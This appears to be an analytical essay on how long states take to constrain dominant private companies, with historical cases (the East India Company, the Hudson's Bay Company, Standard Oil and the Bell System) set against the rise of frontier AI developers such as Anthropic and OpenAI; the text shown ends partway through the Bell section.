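# How Long States Take to Respond to Private Power: Four Historical Monopolies and AI Developers

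## What the lag is and how to measure it

Some private companies have held power over the price of a necessity, over a territory or, in one case, over an army. People usually associate such power with governments, and states have often taken decades to limit it, even after officials, courts or newspapers had publicly described it. A *response lag* is the time from when a company's dominance is evident to when the state effectively constrains it.

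Standard Oil refined roughly nine tenths of the oil in the United States by about 1880, but the Supreme Court did not order its breakup until 1911. Rank changes much faster among frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was earning more than twice as much as Anthropic. By the end of July, Anthropic was reportedly taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter.

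Societies survived long delays in responding to the kerosene and telephone monopolies, though the delays did harm. It is less clear whether they could survive an equally long delay with AI, because the power of AI developers may grow within years and may become irreversible before institutions respond.

### The four companies

The historical evidence comes from four companies. The two oldest were chartered companies. A royal or state charter created such companies, usually giving them a trade monopoly and sometimes the power to govern and wage war.

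Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave its London merchants the English monopoly on trade with Asia. By the nineteenth century the company had a private army and an administration, and it collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). It ruled people in India, while most of its shareholders lived in Britain.

Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, with exclusive rights to trade, settle and manage the lands around Hudson Bay. The grant disregarded the sovereignty of the Indigenous peoples who already lived there, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Royal Charter for Incorporating the Hudson's Bay Company* notes. The territory, Rupert's Land, covered 3.9 million square kilometers according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rupert's Land (Plain-Language Summary)*, about two fifths the area of present-day Canada. By 1870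 it held 97 trading posts, according to the University of Victoria's *Rupert's Land*.

John D. Rockefeller and partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within about a decade, it controlled most American oil refining and much of the pipeline network. That let it dictate terms to anyone else who wanted to make and sell kerosene, the common lamp fuel of the time.

The Bell System was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the local telephone and manufacturing companies it controlled until 1984. For most of the twentieth century, it ran most American telephones and nearly all long-distance lines. It also made its own equipment and for decades decided what customers could plug into the network.

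### Power beyond market share

The four companies became a matter for the state because they had power that went beyond a large market share. A firm with 90 percent of the accordion market has a monopoly but almost no power. Singh and Reuel start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one actor can carry out its own will despite resistance. They adapt it to companies and governments, each of which has power to the extent that it can influence, constrain or enable what the other does by political, economic or technical means. Private power in this sense has several components, and market share roughly measures only one of them.

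That one is control of a necessity, something buyers cannot do without and cannot easily get elsewhere. Even here, market share figures can mislead. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots that run on general AI models. The company that supplies the model or the cloud service may shape what the robots can do, who gets access and how costly it is to switch, even while the market of firms that use the robots looks fragmented. An official who counted only those firms would miss the supplier they all depend on.

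Revenue on the scale of a state's is another ingredient. Singh and Reuel compare the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI with the gross domestic product of small countries, but the comparison is weak because a valuation reflects all expected future profits and GDP counts one year's output. Valuations are also volatile. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on November 19, 2026, its first day of trading. By mid-afternoon the shares were about 17 percent below that peak, though the company's power had not changed. Revenue is a steadier guide. Anthropic's was $17 billion for the September quarter, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). Many national governments collect less than that in a year.

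Influence over lawmakers is hard to measure, but it bears most directly on delay, because a company that can sway a legislature can lengthen the state's response lag. Singh and Reuel point to lobbying and to the threat of moving to a country with weaker rules. They also cite the scholar Coroado, who doubts that technology companies will ever replace states but thinks their wealth may let them capture, subdue or ignore the institutions that are supposed to regulate them.

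Some companies govern, in that they take on functions normally left to governments, such as taxing, policing or making war. The chartered companies are a clear example. According to a University of Oxford case study, states gave them quasi-official powers over the territories where they traded, and valued them chiefly as a way to raise money and exploit foreign markets. The state had therefore handed over much of the power it later had to take back, rather than simply overlooking the companies' growth. Singh and Reuel write that governments likewise build up AI companies, with subsidies or favorable rules, as well as restrain them.

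A company can hold private power without having all of these ingredients. Standard Oil never governed a territory, and the Hudson's Bay Company's revenue was small compared with the British state's.

### The three parts of a response lag

The practice of dividing a delay into parts comes from the study of economic policy. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divided the lag in a government's response to booms and slumps into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He used this division to argue that taxes and welfare payments that adjust automatically would do less harm than measures that politicians have to debate and pass once they notice a problem, because automatic adjustments skip the first lag and shorten the second.

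Friedman numbered his three lags in that paper but did not name them. Economists now usually group the first two as the *inside lag*, the time a government takes to act after a shock, and call the third the *outside lag*, the time the action takes to influence the economy. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* shows how much the two can differ in length. A central bank can decide on and carry out a policy change in less than a day, then wait about six months for it to affect the economy. A tax change can spend many months in Congress before it takes effect.

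OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy*, another textbook chapter, describes recognition, legislative and implementation lags. Similar names fit private power best. For a dominant company, the *recognition lag* is the time a government takes to recognize that the dominance is a problem it must deal with. The *decision lag* is the time it takes to decide on action, whether through a legislature, a ministry or a court. The *implementation lag* is the time that action takes to have an effect. OpenStax ends the implementation lag when the government's projects start. That would be too early for a monopoly, because a company can carry on much as before during years of appeals against a law that has already passed.

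Friedman measures the lag in responding to a recession from when the need for action arises. The response lag for a company starts at *evident dominance*, which is usually later. Evident dominance means control of a market, territory or function that officials, courts or the press have publicly documented, so that the state can no longer say it did not know. Unlike a recession, a dominant company can also stretch every part of the delay by disputing the figures, lobbying against bills and appealing judgments.

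The lag ends with an *effective response*, which is state action after which the company can no longer exercise the power that prompted the action. A law, settlement or inquiry that addresses the power but leaves the company able to go on much as before is a *partial measure* and does not end the lag. Liu sets a lower bar for governments facing AI-driven robots. Under that definition, a new enforceable obligation ends the lag, as does the opening of a formal regulatory or competition review, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Liu's bar makes sense for a technology whose effects nobody has yet measured well, where the first thing to find out is whether institutions have begun to act. For a company that has been dominant for decades, it ends the lag too soon, because a review can run for years without changing prices.

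### One company, four dates

An invented example shows how much these choices affect the measured lag. In 1850 a salt company buys its last large rival, and from then on it sells nine tenths of the country's salt. In 1868 a parliamentary committee publishes the company's market share and prices. In 1872 parliament passes a first law, which requires the company to print its price list. The company complies but keeps charging the same prices. In 1895, after a long court fight over a stronger act, rivals win access to the salt works and the company can no longer set the price.

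| Clock starts | Clock stops at the first law (1872) | Clock stops at effective constraint (1895) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance reached (1850) | 22 years | 45 years |
| Dominance documented (1868) | 4 years | 27 years |

The same history can give a lag of 4 years or 45, depending on how the lag is defined. A minister defending the government's record would choose 4, while a historian of household budgets might well choose 45, because families overpaid for salt the whole time. The definitions above give 27 years. They exclude the years before 1868, when the state could still claim it didn't know about the problem, and they don't count the law of 1872 as a response, because it changed nothing that mattered to salt buyers.

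Measuring the lag from the date of documentation makes a state that does not investigate seem quicker to respond. Had the committee done its work in 1855, the lag would be 40 years instead of 27, although households would have paid no more. Liu similarly notes that a government may respond quickly to everything it can see while its reporting covers only a small share of what is going on. Any figure for the lag should therefore appear with the number of hidden years before documentation (18 for the salt company), even though those years are not part of the lag.

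The example's four dates are not enough to separate the three parts of the lag, so it needs two more. Suppose ministers accepted in 1871 that salt prices were their business, and parliament passed the stronger act in 1889. Recognition then took 3 years, decision 18 and implementation 6. The decision lag includes the useless law of 1872, which was one of the measures parliament tried before it settled on one that worked. Better statistics might have shortened the recognition lag, but they would have done little to shorten the decision lag, because everyone concerned already had the numbers by then.

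### Delay without failure

Part of any lag is due process, in which the company gets notice, sees the evidence, answers it and can appeal. A lag of 27 years therefore does not by itself show that the government did anything wrong. A government able to break up a company in a week could do it to any company, including a law-abiding one that competes with a minister's relatives.

Legislatures are also slow when few people object. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 US federal documents on AI, including several enacted measures that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest, a section on hydrology research fellowships at the National Weather Service that included AI as a possible research topic, took 664 days. A measure on AI training for government purchasing staff took 445 days. These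 are examples of slow measures and can't be used to estimate the average, but neither threatened a powerful company. A year or two of decision lag may be a normal part of lawmaking, and only delay beyond that needs a special explanation.

Slow lawmaking can do harm even when every step of it was proper. Hung and colleagues accept that sound law needs careful deliberation but worry about urgent cases, noting that fewer than 100 days separated two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that AI capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. In its example, some rules decide which models need risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which may make such thresholds less effective.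 OpenStax warns of a similar problem in economic policy, where a government can end up responding to the economy of two or three years ago.

Some dominance also fades without state action. If a government had opened a case in January 2026 against OpenAI as the AI developer with the most revenue, by August it would have been pursuing the second largest, though no state had caused the change. But one company losing its lead doesn't mean that the leading companies have become less dominant. OpenAI kept growing, and the company that overtook it was another AI developer. By You and Bye's figures, the two companies' combined revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion over those months. Their dominance had faded little for the buyers and governments that depend on them.

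A government practices *forbearance* when it has the legal means to constrain a company and chooses not to. It often justifies this by predicting that competition will constrain the company instead. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, a Brookings paper on the dispute over active economic policy, quotes Friedman on our limited ability to predict what a system will do if left alone and what it will do if someone intervenes. Critics of active policy used this point against intervention, but it counts equally against waiting for a monopoly to decay, because that depends on predicting what the market will do if left alone.

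## When dominance becomes evident: Standard Oil

The Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in May 1911. The response lag was 32 years if the company's dominance became evident in 1879, when state investigators questioned oilmen under oath, but two years if it became evident in 1909, when a federal court first ruled that the company had monopolized the oil trade.

A historian could measure a state's response time from when a company's market share passed some level, when public documents described its control, when a court found a monopoly, or when the monopoly became a political issue. For Standard Oil these dates are decades apart, so it is a good case for deciding which one to use.

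### How Standard Oil reached nine tenths of refining

Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company* (Montague, 1904), which draws on official inquiries and mostly defends the company, reports that Standard made about 4 percent of the country's refined oil that year, and that it and its allies made 95 percent by 1879. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) gives 90 percent. Both of these later figures are for refining. Standard controlled only a small part of crude oil production, though popular accounts sometimes credit it with 90 percent of that too.

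Railroads did much to bring this about. They were losing money competing for freight, and in January 1872 three of them signed contracts with the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners in which Rockefeller and his associates held 900 of the 2,000 shares. The refiners would divide their shipments among the railroads in fixed proportions so that the railroads could stop undercutting one another. In return, the railroads would give the group rebates on its own oil, pay it *drawbacks* (a share of the freight charges on its competitors' oil), and hand over the competitors' shipping records.

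Oil producers protested so violently that the railroads never carried out the plan. For a few months, though, refiners outside the group expected it to ruin them, and Rockefeller used those months to buy out his Cleveland rivals. In 1874 and 1875 Standard bought leading refiners in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York and kept the purchases secret. The journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company describes an affidavit in which Rockefeller swore that the purchases had never happened. The Observatory has reprinted that part of the history online as *Chapter 14*.

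This secrecy makes market share alone a poor basis for choosing a starting date, because nobody could calculate Standard's share without knowing which firms it owned. Many of the refiners that Standard bought kept their old names, so an official who counted firms in 1877 would have found plenty that looked independent.

### The inquiries of 1879

The public was angry at Standard Oil before it had good information about the company. In 1878 new wells in McKean County, Pennsylvania, were producing oil faster than anyone could store it, and producers had to sell cheaply to Standard and its allies. In the oil town of Bradford, masked men marched through the streets and groaned outside the buyers' offices. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued several railroads and a pipeline company allied with Standard, and the state indicted Standard's officers for conspiracy in restraint of trade. The parties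 settled the suits, and prosecutors eventually dropped the indictment. Montague thought the cases were based on little except popular excitement.

In 1879 the New York Assembly set up a committee to investigate the railroads, and Pennsylvania and Ohio held their own inquiries. In the New York committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Railroads*, a questioner asked one witness why there was now "one refiner instead of fifty". The witness answered that Standard's capital was only part of the reason, and that its men were "smarter fellows than I am, a good deal". Henry H. Rogers, a partner in a firm that Standard had secretly bought, would admit only that his firm worked "in harmony" with Standard.

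From 1879 the public record therefore showed that one group refined nearly all the country's oil, so under the definition of evident dominance, the response time is measured from that year. The group's dominance had been hidden for perhaps a year, because the company had only just reached that share. Outsiders still did not know what legal arrangement held the group together.

### The trust and the holding company

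In *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), Chief Justice Edward White described the company's successive legal forms. Popular accounts often confuse two of them.

Ohio, like most states then, did not let one corporation own shares in another. Standard's lawyers got around this with a trust, first in 1879 and in fuller form in January 1882. The owners of some 40 companies gave their shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The trustees voted the shares, chose the companies' directors and paid the pooled profits to the certificate holders. The trust was only an agreement among individuals. It had no charter and filed no reports with any state, and for six years outsiders did not know its terms.

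A holding company, by contrast, is a corporation that owns shares in others. The trustees had set up the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey in 1882 as an ordinary subsidiary with $3 million of capital. It became the holding company in 1899, after New Jersey loosened its corporation law. The owners rewrote its charter, raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and swapped its new shares for the shares of the other companies.

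A court ruled against the Standard Oil trust in 1892, but the judgment did not settle the matter because the owners replaced the trust with a structure that the court could not reach. The ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* conflates the trust with the later holding company, describing the 1882 arrangement as a holding company called Standard Oil of New Jersey. This wrongly implies that the federal government left one structure alone for 24 years before suing.

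### The Ohio suit and the Sherman Act

In February 1888 a committee of the New York Senate got Rockefeller to produce the trust agreement. His lawyer asked the committee not to publish it in full, but it did so in its report. The committee valued the trust's property at no less than $148 million. A US House committee began a similar inquiry in March and devoted about 1,000 of the 1,500 pages of its report to Standard. Congress was then considering bills to ban combinations that fixed prices or limited output. The House committee's members saw that the trustees might escape such a ban, because they swore that they merely held shares and distributed dividends.

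Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act on July 2, 1890. Section 1 outlaws every contract, "combination in the form of trust or otherwise", or conspiracy that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. Section 2 makes it a crime to monopolize, or attempt to monopolize, any part of that trade. Each offense carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government could also ask a court to stop the violation. More than a dozen states already had antitrust laws, but they had no power over trade between states. According to Chief Justice White's 1911 opinion in the Standard Oil case, Congress acted chiefly because people feared what the trusts would do with their wealth, and partly because its members doubted that any federal common law covered monopolies.

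Ohio had sued Standard Oil's Ohio company eight weeks earlier, in May 1890, under existing law. The state's attorney general, David Watson, had found the Standard agreement in a fifty-cent book on trusts that he bought in 1889 while running for re-election. Under the agreement, owners had transferred 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares to the trustees, most of whom lived in other states. Watson concluded that the company had given up control of its affairs in breach of Ohio law. Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio Republican and a friend of Rockefeller, warned him by letter that the suit endangered his political future. A later attorney general alleged that there were also repeated offers of bribes, but Lamoreaux considers the charge difficult to substantiate.

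In *State v. Standard Oil Co.* (1892), the Ohio Supreme Court found that the trust aimed for a "virtual monopoly" of the oil business throughout the country. The company's defenders said it had made oil better and cheaper. The judges accepted that this might be true but thought the law had to be based on what monopolies usually do, and a monopoly could raise prices whenever it liked.

The judges barred the company from taking part in the trust but let it keep its charter, because Ohio law gave the state only five years to seek forfeiture. The owners had signed the trust agreement in January 1882, and the state said it had learned of it only in late 1889. The company had kept the agreement secret until the deadline passed, and the judges held that the state's ignorance gave it no extra time.

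The judgment was only a partial remedy. When the certificate holders met in March 1892 to dissolve the trust, the company's lawyer assured them that the companies would do the same business and that the holders' share of the earnings would not change. The federal government later said that the trustees had moved their shares in 64 of the trust's 84 companies into the remaining 20, which the same men controlled. Tarbell found that almost half the trust's certificates, 477,881 of 972,500, were still outstanding four years after the meeting, while dividends went out as usual. Ohio began contempt proceedings in 1897, and the move to New Jersey followed.

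### From the Act to the breakup

Federal officials did not use the Sherman Act against Standard Oil for 16 years after Congress passed it. Courts first applied the Act to labor unions, reasoning that strikes and boycotts restrained trade, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. The Supreme Court ruled in *E.C. Knight* in 1895 that the Act did not cover manufacturing. Federal judges also feared undermining the states' authority over the corporations they had chartered. Later rulings reduced these doubts, including the 1904 ruling against Northern Securities, a railroad holding company.

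Tarbell's articles began to appear in *McClure's* magazine in 1902 and turned an old grievance of refiners and oil producers into a national one. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered an investigation in 1905. On November 15, 1906, the government sued Standard Oil of New Jersey, 70 other companies and partnerships, and seven men, including Rockefeller.

An examiner spent 21 months on the evidence, and the record filled 23 volumes and about 12,000 pages. The trial court ruled for the government in 1909. The Supreme Court heard arguments on the appeal in 1910 and again in 1911 before upholding the breakup. The New Jersey company had to hand its subsidiaries' shares back to its own shareholders. The justices gave it at least six months to do so, rather than the 30 days the trial court had allowed.

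The courts considered what Standard's owners had done before 1890 only as evidence of intent. They found a violation in the share transfer of 1899, 20 years after the company's dominance became public.

| Event | Years after 1879 | Place in the response lag |
|---|---|---|
| New York Senate and House inquiries, 1888 | 9 | End of the recognition lag |
| Sherman Act, 1890 | 11 | Decision lag: a general law, not yet a decision about Standard |
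| Ohio judgment, 1892 | 13 | Decision lag: a partial measure |
| Federal suit, 1906 | 27 | End of the decision lag |
| Order to dissolve, 1911 | 32 | End of the implementation lag |

On this reading, recognition took 9 years, decision 18 and implementation 5. The Act did not name Standard Oil, and someone still had to decide to enforce it against the company, so this reading does not count the Act itself as the decision. Counting it would leave 2 years for decision and 21 for implementation.

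The federal government seems to have delayed its suit partly by choice. Between 1890 and 1895 no Supreme Court ruling stood in its way, although Ohio's suit and the company's promise to dissolve the trust may have persuaded federal officials that the matter was being handled. The Court's 1895 decision in *Knight* gave them a better excuse for not suing.

### Whether the market acted first

William Shughart, writing for the Cato Institute in 2025, argues that the Supreme Court decided the case wrongly and that competition had already weakened the monopoly. By 1911 Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70 percent. New oil fields had opened, and Texaco, Gulf and Royal Dutch Shell had become serious rivals. In 1910 gasoline outsold kerosene, the product on which Rockefeller had built the company.

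The breakup also did not harm the owners. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million in May 1911 and more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was praying for another dissolution. The same shareholders owned the 34 successor companies, which mostly operated in different regions. Between October 1911 and January 1913, the price of gasoline almost doubled.

Shughart doubts that Standard did much wrong. Railroads gave rebates to many large shippers, whose full trainloads saved the railroads money. The economist John McGee examined the charge that Standard sold below cost to bankrupt its rivals and found the evidence weak. Tarbell was hardly neutral. Her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, a competitor, and she blamed Rockefeller for ruining her father's barrel business.

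Standard did lose market share, though some estimates put its share before the breakup closer to three quarters. Even by Shughart's figure, the company still had about two thirds of refining three decades after its dominance became evident. The government's complaint also described Standard building or buying refineries and pipelines in the new fields of California, Kansas and Oklahoma. Tarbell's motives can't explain the Ohio judgment, which came ten years before her first article.

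Rockefeller's gains are weak evidence that the breakup failed. Michael Reksulak and colleagues, whom Shughart cites, tested several explanations for the gains, including that investors expected the breakup to be ineffective, and found support for none. An owner can also grow richer while his company loses its power to shut out rivals, and the government sued because of that power.

One of Shughart's own examples in his Cato Institute essay counts against the monopoly. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana subsidiary, developed thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the usable gasoline from a barrel of crude. Managers at Standard's headquarters thought building it at full scale was foolhardy. Burton got permission only after the breakup made the Indiana company independent, and the other successors later copied the process. A company that refines most of the country's oil can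 hold back the whole industry when it turns down a good idea, though Shughart treats the episode as a lesson about large organizations in general.

The main reply to the revisionists is about how Standard became dominant. Lamoreaux draws on work by Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, who found that a refinery could reach the lowest costs at a much smaller size than Standard's. When some firms in an industry form a cartel, the firms outside it usually benefit because they can undercut the members. Cleveland's independent refiners instead sold out at prices they thought too low, which makes sense if they expected the railroads to favor the South Improvement group. Drawbacks are the hardest part of the scheme to defend, because a payment on a competitor's oil could not reward Standard for filling trains, as a rebate on its own oil might.

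Price data do not clearly support either side. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s and then stayed roughly level, adjusted for inflation. The gap between crude and refined oil prices halved in the same decade and then stopped shrinking, although refining methods kept improving. Standard may have kept the savings from those later improvements, but nobody can observe what a competitive industry would have charged.

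The delay also gave other industries time to copy the trust. Similar combinations formed in whiskey, sugar, lead and cottonseed oil, and between 1896 and 1904 mergers consolidated about 1,800 firms into nearly 160 combinations. By Lamoreaux's conservative estimate, a third of these started out controlling more than 70 percent of their markets. An earlier judgment against Standard might have discouraged some of them, though probably not the ones that grew by inventing better products.

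Firms that became dominant after 1911 faced clearer law. Under White's *rule of reason*, size alone did not break the law, but combining as many companies as Standard had raised a presumption that the owners meant to monopolize. Proof that they had set out to exclude competitors made the presumption conclusive. The Court used the same rule to break up the American Tobacco Company, also in 1911.

Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard should be broken up but objected to the Court's rule of reason. In the 1890s the Court had refused to read the word "unreasonable" into the Sherman Act, and Harlan feared that companies would now feel free to restrain trade as long as they could call the restraint reasonable. In 1914 Congress banned specific practices in the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission to police unfair methods of competition.

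Better laws did not guarantee quick action. The Bell System kept its telephone monopoly until 1984. The economist Schaller, who studied the antitrust statutes that 39 states passed in this era, describes the evidence on whether antitrust intervention promotes competition as mixed. The revisionists are right that the government acted after the market had begun to change, but a remedy that comes too late to do much good is as much a reason to act sooner as not to act.

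### When no law yet forbids the conduct

The decision lag has to start from facts that officials can establish without a law against monopoly, such as who refines the oil and who controls the pipelines, because the time spent writing that law is part of the lag. If dominance counted as evident only once a court had found it unlawful, Standard Oil's lag would start in 1892 and last 19 years, or start in 1909 and last two. A legislature that did nothing would also look prompt, because no court can find a violation where no law forbids monopoly, and the lag would never start.

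Public anger at Standard Oil recurred too often to mark a single starting date. Oil producers protested in 1872 and again in 1878. In 1884 the Ohio legislature chose the father of Standard's treasurer for the US Senate amid accusations of bribery, which investigators never proved. The *Columbus Times*, which Tarbell quotes in The Observatory's *Chapter 13*, declared that the monopoly "must be destroyed". Twenty years later Tarbell's own readers were angry again. Public anger helps explain when politicians act, but it does not reliably show what they knew.

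Public documentation works best of the four but has limits. Officials in 1879 knew that Standard controlled refining, but they did not know about the trust agreements and had no federal statute that made the control illegal. Dominance is therefore evident once officials know of it, whether or not the company has done anything wrong. They then owe the public a decision, which may be a new law or a reasoned choice to leave the company alone.

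The lack of an antitrust law also explains only part of this delay. Watson relied on ordinary corporation law, and Ohio could have brought much the same suit in 1882 if its officials had seen the trust agreement. Congress passed the Sherman Act 11 years after the state inquiries of 1879, and the federal government took another 16 years to use it against Standard Oil, which had done more than any other company to prompt the law.

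## What counts as an effective response: the Bell telephone monopoly

The federal government first sued the Bell System in July 1913 and obtained a court order against it eight months later. Over the following decades, federal officials ran the telephone network for a year, Congress passed two major laws about it, regulators investigated it, and the Justice Department sued twice more. Bell still controlled most American telephones at the end of 1983. It is hard to decide when the response lag ended for Bell because several of these measures looked like the end of it at the time, whereas the difficulty with Standard Oil was deciding when the lag began.

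How long a state took to respond depends on what counts as an effective response. A lenient standard requires only that a *binding rule exists*, meaning a law or court order that the company must obey. A stricter one requires that *conduct changes*, so that the company permanently gives up a practice the state objected to. Two other standards are that *dependence ends*, when customers and rivals can get what they need without going through the company, and that *structure changes*, when the company loses the parts that gave it its power. For Bell, these standards give lags from eight months to about 73 years.

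### The first suit and the Kingsbury Commitment

Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave his company a legal monopoly until they expired in 1893 and 1894. About 6,000 independent companies then started up, mostly in towns Bell had never wired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. By 1907 the independents owned about half the country's telephones. Hundreds of towns had two telephone systems, and a customer on one could not call a customer on the other.

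Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, wanted a single national network. He bought independent companies and refused to connect the remaining rivals. He also advertised his aim across the country with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service", so it was hidden for hardly any time before the state's lag in responding to Bell began.

In July 1913 the Justice Department sued Bell in Portland, Oregon, accusing it of buying independent telephone companies to create a monopoly in the Northwest. A newspaper report, *Dissolution of Alleged Telephone Combine on Pacific Coast Is Sought*, called the suit the first attempt to apply the Sherman Act to telephones. The department left it to Congress to decide whether telephone service should be a monopoly.

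To avoid fighting a breakup in court, AT&T's vice president Nathan Kingsbury sent the attorney general a letter on December 19, 1913, making three promises that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. It would not buy a competing telephone company if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated interstate telephone service, objected. It would also let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. President Wilson called the offer "very gratifying" in a letter to his attorney general the same day (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913).

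AT&T gave up little. Western Union had never been a successful rival in long-distance telephone service. Independent companies could connect only for calls between exchanges more than 50 miles apart, and each call cost an extra ten cents and had to travel entirely over Bell's wires. Their customers could call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them.

The Oregon suit ended in March 1914 with a decree that Bell accepted. In *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that Bell companies had combined to monopolize telephone traffic between the northwestern states. Bell's Pacific company had to sell its controlling stake in the Northwestern, a rival long-distance line, within 90 days. Callers in Seattle could now choose their long-distance company, and the Northwestern could place an employee within earshot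 of Bell's operators to hear how they handled the choice. But Bell had already bought the competing exchanges in Seattle and Tacoma and mixed their equipment with its own, and the court considered it impractical to separate them.

In 1919 the same court let Bell buy its rival in Portland too, reasoning in its *Order Modifying Decree* that a single telephone system would be best for the residents. By then the Justice Department had loosened Kingsbury's promise about buying competitors. From 1914 it let Bell buy an independent in a town that had two systems. From 1917 Bell could buy an independent system if it sold the same number of *stations* (customer telephones) to independents elsewhere. The companies swapped customers, leaving more and more towns with only one telephone company.

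The historian Richard John thinks the settlement deserves more credit, and argues in *One Great Medium?* that it had major consequences for AT&T, its rivals and American business. AT&T's own figures, reprinted in History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, partly support him. Bell bought about 136,000 stations in 1912 but only about 30,000 a year from 1914 to 1916. Purchases had already dropped in 1913, before Kingsbury wrote his letter, so the letter may not explain the whole decline. In 1918 and 1919, under the swap rule, Bell sold more stations than it bought. The commitment slowed Bell for a few years, but it was a partial measure because Bell kept its local companies, its long-distance lines and Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary.

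### Federal control and federal permission

The Post Office took over the country's telephones on August 1, 1918, during the First World War. No other measure went as far, because AT&T lost control of its network for a year. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had pressed for federal ownership of interstate communications for years, but officials spent the year merging telephone companies, as AT&T had wanted, and then returned the network to its shareholders. This change of structure was too brief to count as an effective response.

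Congress then made it easier for Bell to grow. The Willis-Graham Act, formally *An Act To amend section 407 of the Transportation Act of 1920* (1921), let telephone companies ask the ICC to approve a merger. If the commission found after a public hearing that this would benefit customers and the public, no other federal law could make the merger unlawful. The Act replaced Kingsbury's promise about acquisitions.

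The ICC approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered between 1921 and 1934. In those years Bell bought about 1.1 million stations and sold about 150,000. Its share of the country's telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, when it also owned 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

In 1934 a congressional committee admitted that federal regulation of the telephone monopoly had been "nominal", largely because Congress had not given the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) enough money to enforce the law. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation* describes how Congress then created a specialized regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), through the Communications Act of 1934. Telephone companies had to file their rates with the FCC, keep them reasonable and connect other carriers on reasonable request. AT&T's president, Walter Gifford,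 fought proposals to let the FCC cancel contracts and to make Bell seek competitive bids for its equipment. Congress left some of the most difficult issues, including AT&T's dealings with Western Electric, for the FCC to investigate.

Commissioner Paul Walker led the inquiry and published his proposed report in 1938. He found that Bell's local companies were overpaying Western Electric and passing the cost on to customers in their telephone bills. State regulators had been unable to stop this because they had to regulate each local company separately, while Bell took its profits as one system. According to Time's *Faults Found*, Walker thought telephone rates could fall by 25 percent without reducing Bell's net earnings, and he wanted the FCC to regulate Western Electric as a public utility.

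Gifford protested, correctly, that Walker had not let AT&T cross-examine witnesses or put its own evidence on the record, and this made the findings easier to attack. The FCC toned down the most controversial parts in its final report of June 1939, and Congress passed no law in response. Bell now had a regulator with real powers over its rates, but it had kept its equipment business and its share of the market.

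### The consent decree of 1956

The Justice Department sued again in January 1949, this time over telephone equipment. It wanted to split Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies, make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding, and force Bell to license its patents.

Harold Greene, the judge who later oversaw the breakup, recounts the negotiations in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983). AT&T's general counsel recorded that in 1953 Attorney General Herbert Brownell told him "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", and defense officials also sided with the company. The two sides settled in January 1956, and after a brief hearing a judge approved the *consent decree*, a court order that both parties accept.

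The decree limited Bell to regulated communications services and Western Electric to making equipment for Bell. Bell had to license its existing patents for free and its later patents for reasonable royalties. It did not have to sell anything. At the time, it owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones, and Western Electric made more than 90 percent of telephone equipment. Stanley Barnes, a judge who defended the settlement, thought that confining Bell to a regulated business would be enough to prevent excessive prices. But in 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit".

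*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that the free patents mattered a great deal. The 7,820 patents made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. About 58 percent were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, did basic science and had done military work during the Second World War.

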